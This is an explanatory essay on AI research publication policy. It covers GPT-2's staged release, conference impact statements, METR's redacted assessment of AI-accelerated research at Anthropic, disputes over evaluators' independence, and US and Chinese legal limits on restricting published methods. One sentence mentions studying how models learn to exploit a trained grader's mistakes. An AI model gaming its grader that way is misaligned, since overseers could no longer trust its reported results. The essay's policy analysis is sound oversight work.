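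Published methods also let people outside the large companies do safety research. A university group that knows how GRPO works can use a small model and a few GPUs to study how models learn to exploit a trained grader's mistakes. If only a handful of companies knew how to train reasoning models, almost no one outside them could look for such problems.

Lower prices benefit attackers as well as other users. Commey cites AISI's estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a computer network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Better algorithms explain only part of the difference, since companies also set their own profit margins. But a school or a small criminal group that could not afford the most expensive model may be able to afford the cheapest.

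The effect on power is harder to judge. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that less openness would give a few wealthy research groups and countries disproportionate control over AI. They also want clear procedures for deciding what to withhold, so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. As Commey points out, withholding a model protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it delays any attacker. Openness can also be self-interested, when a company gives away something its competitor sells and leaves other people to suffer the harm from misuse.

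Publishing algorithms limits concentration only among those who can use them. Even if everyone knows the best methods, the organisations with the most chips still train the best models, as Bostrom argued in 2017. Publication helps a company like Moonshot compete with OpenAI but does little directly for people who have no chips.

### What publication costs

When published methods shrink a developer's lead, the developer has less time for safety work, as Bostrom warned. It also has less reason to check whether a new ability is dangerous before releasing it, if a rival will release something similar within weeks.

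The effect on compute limits can be put in numbers. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a dangerous model by a factor *G*, while other progress cuts it by a factor *g* each year. For a group with a fixed number of chips, having the method brings the first possible training run forward by

$$
\Delta T=\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.
$$

If *g* is 3, a method with a gain of 1.5 brings the run forward by about four months, and one with a gain of 3 by a year. But publication causes this only if the method would otherwise still have been secret when the group was ready to train. If the group is three years away and someone else would have published the method in four months, early publication makes no direct difference to the group.

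Publishing also has an indirect effect, because other researchers can start building on the method four months sooner. A laboratory that withholds alone may therefore delay progress very little. But if most laboratories withheld their methods, the delay would be much longer, because rediscovery would take more time, fewer people would combine one another's ideas, and *g* itself might fall. This is the practical reason Shevlane and Dafoe advise choosing the policy one would want the whole field to adopt.

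Defenders also lose time. If a published method let open-weight developers catch up at cyber attacks two months sooner, the five months' notice that defenders get in AISI's latest results would shrink to three. Three months would still be enough to fix an urgent software flaw, but perhaps not to install the fix on every machine that needs it.

### Safety research that also raises capability

Some research makes models both safer and more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method to teach systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions and give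 fewer false or offensive answers. Human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way over the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method became a basis for commercial chatbots.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a more recent case. DeepSeek used the skill of finding faults in proofs to train a better prover, and people will need the same kind of skill to check the work of very capable AI systems.

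One argument for publishing such research is that companies would find the profitable part anyway. They have strong reasons to look for anything that makes models more useful, so secrecy might delay poorly funded safety researchers more than it delays rival companies. The argument is weaker for a result that companies have overlooked, or one that removes the main obstacle to using a model. If customers distrust an AI agent because it ignores instructions, a method that fixes this will make the agent safer and also lead customers to use many more agents. Developers can also describe almost any improvement as safety research, so that label is not enough to justify publication.

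Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and favor publishing those. This works when defensive work can be separated from work that improves capability. A laboratory could publish a test that reveals deception in models without publishing how it trained the model it tested. It could not separate the two in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the same procedure makes a model both safer and more capable. Navaie proposes a scale with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about dangerous information. Someone would still have to judge how much a given safety result adds to capability, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

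### What secrecy costs oversight

When a company keeps its methods secret, outsiders find it harder to judge the risks it is taking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot, though little of it may reach the public. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

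METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could say that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

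Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also serious. If the evidence showed how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, publishing it could help competitors do the same, and METR's report on a possible danger would have made that danger worse.

Redaction prevents readers from checking the reasoning, which was difficult in this case. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The figures it did publish are also open to dispute. On Anthropic's own index of ability, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but METR got only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be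 less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Outsiders with the internal data might be able to tell which explanation is right. Meanwhile, people draw large conclusions from the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

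METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

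Deeper access seems to lead to more redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had read only its internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen extensive research data. Evaluators who see more can reach better-founded conclusions, but they also have more evidence the company wants to keep from competitors.

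### The dispute over evaluators' reports

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require the information that companies most want to protect.

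Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, cites the Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that new firms needed its approval for their reports until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI said it did not want to approve entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators are free to mention any large cuts.

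Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Agencies and companies ask the public for the same kind of trust when they warn about weaknesses in cryptography without describing them.

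That trust depends on the evaluators' independence. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also has evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

A company can often protect a training method without hiding what the resulting model does, because evaluators can test the model and publish its scores. The speed of its research is harder to report without giving away protected information. The best evidence is in the research records, such as how much compute an experiment used and what it achieved, and a competitor could learn from those records.

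## What have AI developers and conferences done about publication?

In 2018, AI researchers with a new method normally posted the paper online, and often the code as well. Hardly any laboratories checked papers for possible misuse before publication. Since then, developers and conferences have tried several voluntary measures, including releasing one language model in stages and adopting a rule of publishing nothing by default. More recently, large companies have become secretive mainly for commercial reasons, which makes it harder to tell when they are withholding something because it is dangerous.

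### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI released a version about a twelfth of the size, but not the full model's weights, the training data or the training code.

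OpenAI did publish a technical paper on GPT-2, a Transformer trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The model was much like its predecessor but more than ten times larger. The experiment therefore tested whether a developer can usefully withhold a model's weights after publishing the method, and it provides less evidence about withholding the method itself.

In May OpenAI announced that it would release larger versions in stages, and it let outside researchers study the models in the meantime. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text the models generated.

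| Month in 2019 | Weights in the released model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI alone decided when to move to the next stage. It weighed how easily people could get coherent text from each model, how soon others would copy the model, the demand for good uses, and whether anyone had misused the earlier versions. It gave no threshold for any of these. OpenAI became more willing to release the largest model because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the second largest.

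*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, describes how staff looked for misuse of GPT-2. They watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and found some talk of misusing the model but no working tools. The talk had declined by mid-May. Staff attributed the talk to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning had created some of the attention hazard that Bostrom describes. They could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing, though they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

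The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study how GPT-2 could be misused and whether its text could be detected. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but concluded that this was too low for a detector to work alone. If 1% of a million posts came from a model, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, it would catch 9,500 machine posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and its detector was still well short of that when the delay ended.

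Meanwhile, other groups were replicating GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had succeeded. A student in Munich planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had never worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model, and used about $50,000 worth of computing provided by Google. Their replica had 1.5 billion weights and predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. The team had tried several times to contact OpenAI, without success.

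The Brown replica came out about six months after OpenAI's announcement, when OpenAI had released only its 774-million-weight model. For the last few months that OpenAI withheld its full model, anyone could already download a similar one. OpenAI recognised the problem, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version.

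By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, because the model may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to mainly affect people with little or moderate skill, which seems right because a state agency could have done what the Brown students did.

Later developers had trouble keeping to a staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

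### Impact statements at conferences

A conference can set a rule for thousands of researchers at once. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, required authors to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Reviewers could flag papers for ethical problems, and the organisers rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions on those grounds.

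Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements for a study published in 2021. Some authors named specific consequences and others wrote in vague terms. The subjects they raised included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded in 2022 that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives. Both studies analysed what authors wrote, so they cannot show whether writing a statement led anyone to change or withhold a paper.

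In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that covers both reproducibility, including the sharing of code and data, and effects on society, including harm. Making research reproducible can conflict with preventing harm. Some conferences require authors to publish their data, so a team that thinks its data too dangerous to release may have its paper rejected.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

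The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, began working on publication rules with OpenAI in 2019. The partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations.

| Recommendation | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| State the paper's contribution, its possible consequences and the compute used | Researchers | When writing the paper |
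| Make it normal to discuss consequences | Researchers | Throughout the project |
| Review possible consequences early | Research leaders | From the first idea onwards |
| Commend people who point out possible harm | Research leaders | Throughout the project |
| Judge how well authors have discussed consequences | Conferences and journals | During peer review |
| Review separately whether a paper is too risky to publish | Conferences and journals | Before publication |

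The Partnership wanted authors to discuss what their own result adds, at a length that matches its importance, and to cite other papers for the field's general risks. This would reduce the boilerplate that a general requirement tends to produce, but it works best for research with an obvious use, such as recognising faces. The Partnership noted that a new technique for gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a model's weights, is so far from any application that its possible consequences are almost endless. Most research that makes AI more capable is like this. The paper that introduced GRPO could have included an honest page about consequences without helping a reviewer decide whether to publish it.

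Only the last recommendation could stop a paper, and it applies very late. AI researchers usually post a paper online before or during peer review, and some never submit it to a conference. Rejection denies the paper the prestige of publication, but the method stays public. An early review inside the laboratory has a better chance of keeping the method private, just as a check before the H5N1 experiments would have worked better than an argument over the finished papers. Some companies already had such reviews in 2021, but the Partnership found that they rarely disclosed how the reviews worked.

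### Nondisclosure as the default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a much stricter approach in November 2018, when it made most of its new research "nondisclosed by default". Its staff would keep each result inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release it, usually because of a particular benefit to safety. Under this rule, a dangerous result stays private even if nobody considers its risks, whereas under the usual practice it would be released.

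MIRI withheld results because it worried that they might help others build more capable systems, and because it thought its researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. The policy deprived MIRI's researchers of outside criticism and gave potential recruits less to judge the institute by. At the end of 2020, MIRI said that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The programme may have produced little worth protecting, but outsiders can't tell because they have not seen the results.

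In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable overall, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It distinguished this research from training methods that make models more helpful and honest, and from tests of whether those methods work. The company had also trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only when public models had come closer to matching it.

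Anthropic's definition of capability research included improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms, so it would have covered a method like GRPO, which DeepSeek published eleven months later. Anthropic evidently still applies some version of the rule, since it gave a similar reason in November 2026 for redacting METR's assessment of its research.

### How large companies publish now

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave test scores and described risks but omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons. Four years earlier, it had published its method for GPT-2 but at first withheld the weights. With GPT-4 it withheld both and sold access to the model. The Partnership on AI had asked researchers to report training compute, partly because it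 shows what an attacker would need to train a similar model.

Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had interviewed seven current and former research scientists, reported that the company had tightened its rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the account. Papers on generative AI that the company considers "strategic" have to wait six months before publication, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. Former staff said that DeepMind was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today.

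*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing. It also reports an analysis by the data company Zeki suggesting that the stricter rules made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. In early 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. The rules can't be the main cause, though, because the most common destination for people leaving was Anthropic (25%), which researchers are unlikely to join in order to publish capability research. Pay and the prospect of valuable shares probably mattered more. The departures also weaken the embargo, since someone who changes jobs after two months knows what is in the unpublished papers.

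| Developer | What it has said or done about publishing methods |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, said it generally does not publish capability research; publishes much of its safety research |
| OpenAI | Has withheld the main training details of its leading models since GPT-4 |
| Google DeepMind | Stricter internal review and a six-month wait for some papers, as reported in 2025 |
| Meta | Described the training of Llama 3 at length in 2024; said in 2025 that it would be more careful about what it releases openly |
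| DeepSeek | Publishes papers on its training methods together with its models' weights |
| Moonshot AI | Releases the weights of its leading Kimi models |

The companies with the strongest models now publish less about how they train them than some companies trying to catch up. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* says that this has slowed the exchange of ideas that AI once benefited from. That in turn slows algorithmic progress, which gives defenders and inspectors more time, even if the companies are only protecting their sales.

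In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements of how well its models predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He acknowledged that competitors would learn where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The figures cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used them to show that the models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Outsiders could therefore see that progress on this measure had become about seven times faster, without learning how OpenAI had achieved it.

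### Telling safety from commercial motives

A company that finds a way to halve the cost of training has a commercial reason to keep the method secret and perhaps a safety reason too. Silence is about equally likely under either motive, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from it about which one the company has. The Partnership on AI warned that a company could adopt an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property and present the policy as social responsibility.

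A company's motives are easier to judge when preventing misuse and gaining a competitive advantage would lead to different decisions. A company that cares mainly about misuse should publish findings that embarrass it but help nobody do harm. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish comparisons unfavourable to Gemini is inconsistent with that. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to interpret. A company trying to win customers might be expected to publish such research, so DeepMind may have wanted to avoid helping attackers, or merely to avoid a quarrel with a competitor.

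The length of a delay is also evidence of its purpose. Commercial secrets lose value within months as rivals catch up, while a danger can last for years or disappear in a week when someone fixes a flaw. DeepMind's six-month wait for "strategic" papers, whatever their subject, looks more like a way to protect its lead. Safety would be a more convincing explanation if DeepMind set each paper's delay according to what defenders had to do.

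It also matters whom the company tells. A company worried about an attack would normally warn the people who might be harmed, whereas one protecting a product would tell as few people as possible. OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with researchers studying its misuse, which counts in its favour. Even so, MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers dismissed the original decision as a publicity stunt, and the press attention was useful to OpenAI, which was hiring.

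A disclosure that works against a company's interests is stronger evidence than a statement of principle. Pachocki's figures are an example, although publishing them also advertised how fast OpenAI was improving. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was fairly frank about the secrecy around GPT-4. He told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was then a more important reason for it than safety, but that this would change.

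The best evidence would be a company's record of which papers it held back, what reasons staff wrote down at the time, and what happened when safety and profit conflicted. An outside reviewer could read this record without publishing the methods in it. The reviewer would need the right to report unwelcome conclusions, a right that evaluators and companies are still arguing about. Stan mentions one contract already in use under which laboratories let evaluators publish even confidential details without the company's consent.

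Keeping a method secret delays attackers just as long whether the company wants to protect its profits or prevent misuse. But the company's motive helps predict what it will do later, such as whether it will warn the public about a dangerous ability when the warning would hurt sales.

### What a single developer can still do

A developer unsure whether to publish a method has several options between full release and permanent secrecy. The Partnership on AI lists most of them, and some suit algorithms better than others.

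| Option | What it offers for a training method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a date announced in advance | Commits the developer to openness after a period of preparation | The date may arrive before defences are ready |
| Release after an event, such as a repair or a rival's publication | Ties the delay to its purpose | The developer has to judge when the event has happened |
| Release in stages | Lets the developer watch the effects of each part | Experts may work out the rest from the first part |
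| Permanent partial release | Slows people who need the code or settings | Makes results harder to check |
| Sharing with vetted researchers | Allows criticism and safety research | Leaks, slow negotiations and favouritism |
| Advance notice to defenders | Gives them time to make repairs | It may be unclear whom to tell |

Staged release worked for GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had trained four sizes of the same model. An algorithm has no smaller version to release first, but a developer could publish the improvement in test scores, then the idea, and finally the code and exact settings. This order would mainly delay people who need the code, since skilled competitors could start searching for the idea as soon as they heard of the improvement.

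Sharing with vetted researchers preserves some of the benefits of publication, above all the chance that someone will find a mistake. It took a lot of work at OpenAI, where Solaiman and colleagues had to negotiate each agreement in detail and found no standard form that suited everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, as some genetic databases do. Sharing with more partners also increases the risk of a leak.

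A developer that chooses who gets early access to its models may favor friendly researchers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral board decide instead. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report. The proposal concerns models, but such a board could also choose who reads an unpublished method.

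Advance notice works well in computer security because a flaw usually has an owner who can repair it. The Partnership on AI cites realistic fake video as a case where advance notice works less well, because the forger exploits human eyesight, which no one can repair. A developer could notify researchers who build detectors, but anyone can claim to be such a researcher. The developer of a general training method can warn people about what the resulting model can do without disclosing the method.

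Of these options, giving early notice of abilities and delaying the release of code seems the most useful for a method that would make a dangerous model much cheaper. Defenders get information they can act on, and less skilled attackers have to wait for the code. The case for any delay is much weaker when a competitor is about to publish.

### When other laboratories publish

Suppose laboratory *i* discovers a method at time *d<sub>i</sub>* and waits for a period *w<sub>i</sub>* before publishing it. The method becomes public at

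$$
T_{\text{public}}=\min_i\,(d_i+w_i).
$$

If three laboratories find the method after 0, 3 and 5 months and all wait a year to publish, it stays unpublished for 12 months. If the last one publishes at once, the method is public after five months, even if the first laboratory waits ten years. The length of the delay depends on whichever laboratory publishes first, and that laboratory may never have heard of the rule.

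OpenAI's cases follow this pattern. It planned to withhold the full GPT-2 until it had finished its research, but the Brown students released a replica after six months. It never published the method behind o1, but DeepSeek published one with similar results four months after o1's release. A laboratory that withholds work alone can still protect the public if nobody else is close to the result, and it gains some months before others catch up. Apart from that, the main effect is that it loses credit to whoever publishes.

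To do better, laboratories would have to know what systems the others have, which OpenAI found surprisingly hard to learn in 2019. Before announcing GPT-2, its staff did not know whether other laboratories would soon publish something similar, and afterwards they could not find out how far most attempts to replicate it had progressed. They often did not know whom to contact, and any useful conversation meant discussing confidential systems. The company nevertheless called coordination "difficult, but possible". The Munich student's decision is an example of successful coordination, though such persuasion depends on finding the right person before they publish.

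The Partnership on AI suggested a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who could advise researchers on difficult publication decisions. If several laboratories consulted the same pool, its members could notice that two of them had the same result and propose a common publication date. The laboratories would have to trust the experts with valuable secrets, and the pool would be an obvious target for theft.

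Researchers also need a way to get credit without publishing. Those who wait can lose credit for a discovery, and sometimes a job, to someone who publishes first. They could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished paper, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but can later prove that it existed on that date. This costs almost nothing and, unlike Google's zero-knowledge proof, doesn't have to reveal which problem the author solved. Universities and employers would still have to count such a record as an achievement when hiring.

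Laboratories would also have to agree on which results to hold back. The Partnership on AI points to biology, where laboratories sort work into safety levels with matching precautions. For training methods, an obvious measure would be the compute-equivalent gain, and laboratories could review any method whose gain exceeded an agreed factor. But some methods show their full gain only in very large training runs, so a laboratory might publish one after a small test and learn its importance much later.

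The largest obstacle to an agreement to withhold methods is that some developers benefit from publishing. A company with fewer chips than its rivals can win recruits, users and prestige by being open, and has less of a lead to protect. DeepSeek and Moonshot are in roughly this position. If only American companies agreed to withhold methods, these two could still publish whatever they found, and their papers would become more valuable. To join, they would need something in return, such as access to the withheld methods or to chips, and the American companies would need their government's permission to offer restricted chips.

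## What could governments restrict, and could they enforce it?

A law could bind developers who refuse to join a voluntary agreement, at least within one country. But US law mostly protects publication. Export rules, research policy and court decisions all treat published methods very differently from secret ones, and Congress has made only a few kinds of research secret.

### Why American export rules stop at publication

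The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even when both people are in the same American office. But the regulations exempt information that its owner has made freely available to the public, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. They also exempt the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

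If the department added training methods to its control list, a company might therefore need a licence to send an unpublished method to one engineer abroad, yet it could post the same method online for everyone without one. The rule makes sense as a way to protect science, and because nobody can recall information that is already public. But it is an odd defence against misuse, because it restricts developers who keep their methods secret but not those who publish them.

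National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, sets a similar policy for federally funded research. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needs to control them for national security should classify them. This was meant to prevent a vague category of research that is unclassified but still restricted. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, so it doesn't cover the methods that OpenAI or Anthropic keep secret for commercial reasons. A president could replace the directive without asking Congress.

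### When code counts as speech

In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A district court ruled in 1996 that the code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the licence rule unlawfully restrained Bernstein's speech, but its ruling did not cover object code, the translated form that a machine runs. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled similarly for Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for a course. It added that judges should consider what code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

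Neither case settled the matter. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion to rehear Bernstein's case, and the government then loosened the encryption rules. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

In March 1979 the government persuaded a federal court in Wisconsin to order the magazine *The Progressive* not to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. The court reasoned that people must be alive to benefit from free speech. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The court's order could not stop other people from working out the secret.

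### Secrecy by statute

The order against *The Progressive* relied on the Atomic Energy Act. Since 1946 the Act has made data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they are produced, even by a university physicist who has never seen a government document. The data stay secret until officials declassify them. In 1954 Congress relaxed the Act so that companies could build civilian reactors.

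Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order individual patent applicants not to disclose an invention, and sometimes not to use it, if disclosure could harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year and is renewable, and the inventor can claim compensation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. The Act would cover very little AI research, because researchers can post papers without applying for a patent.

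Prosecutors rarely bring cases over nuclear data. A trial can force them to confirm or reveal more of the secret, so agencies often prefer to discipline a leaker quietly. That works for employees with security clearances, but an agency can't discipline an independent programmer.

### Could Congress make AI research secret?

Mark and Scher examine whether Congress could restrict information about AI as it did information about atomic weapons. They think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss, but not model weights, which are machine instructions that nobody reads. If so, a ban on publishing an algorithm would be a "prior restraint", a ban imposed before the speech takes place, which courts presume is unlawful. Under a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government would have to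 show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

A restriction on publishing a method like GRPO would probably fail the test. The harm from publication might well be irreparable, since nobody can take back a published paper, but it would hardly be direct or immediate, because someone would still have to find chips, data and a base model, train a dangerous system and then use it. The need for scarce inputs gives governments a chance to control misuse, but it also makes stopping publication harder to justify. A restriction on a paper showing how to break encryption in current use would be much more likely to pass, because a reader could use the paper to do harm straight away.

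Working code is harder to classify than algorithms, which are protected, or weights, which are not. Courts have upheld limits on software that gets around copy protection, simulates nuclear reactors or helps people print guns, usually because of what the software does. A judge might protect the equations in a paper but allow limits on a program that runs the whole training process. Such limits would mainly slow down people who can't write the program themselves.

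Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. AI models have since found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, so the government now has better evidence. But that evidence shows what some models can do, and a court would want to know what a particular paper adds.

Even constitutional restrictions on AI research would need a new law. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide a major economic or political question, and no agency has clear authority to classify private AI research. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to require reports on large training runs, was written to secure supplies, not to keep research secret.

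The agency would also be slow. Before a major rule takes effect, it can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and another 90 days in a final review. That is seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about half if it falls threefold a year, and by about three quarters if tenfold. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these steps. This would help it keep up, but outsiders would lose their chance to point out a badly written rule.

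### China's draft controls

China is preparing to control some AI technologies, but it too does not restrict published ones. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of export-controlled technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ministries would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

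Two entries in China's draft catalogue of export-controlled technologies deal directly with misuse. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that one would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the other would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI's help. The commerce ministry worries that "non-state actors" could obtain such tools. A general training method that makes a model better at all kinds of programming, including these tasks, does not obviously fall under either entry.

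The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that Chinese companies could still serve foreign customers through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A company that wants to open-source a restricted technology would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would issue almost as soon as the company applies. Companies could not use this licence to open-source a banned technology.

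The ministries exempt public technology, and so concede that an export rule can do nothing once everyone has the method. Any control has to come before publication. For the restricted technologies, an automatic licence seems to give up most of that control, because the government would learn of a release but would not normally prevent it.

The exemption also gives companies a reason to publish early. A company that expects its method to appear on the final list can publish it now and never need a licence for it, while one that keeps its method private may need permission to share it with a foreign partner. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register before transferring a listed technology. The ministry told reporters that registration is meant to help it learn what companies want to export and guard against risks (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

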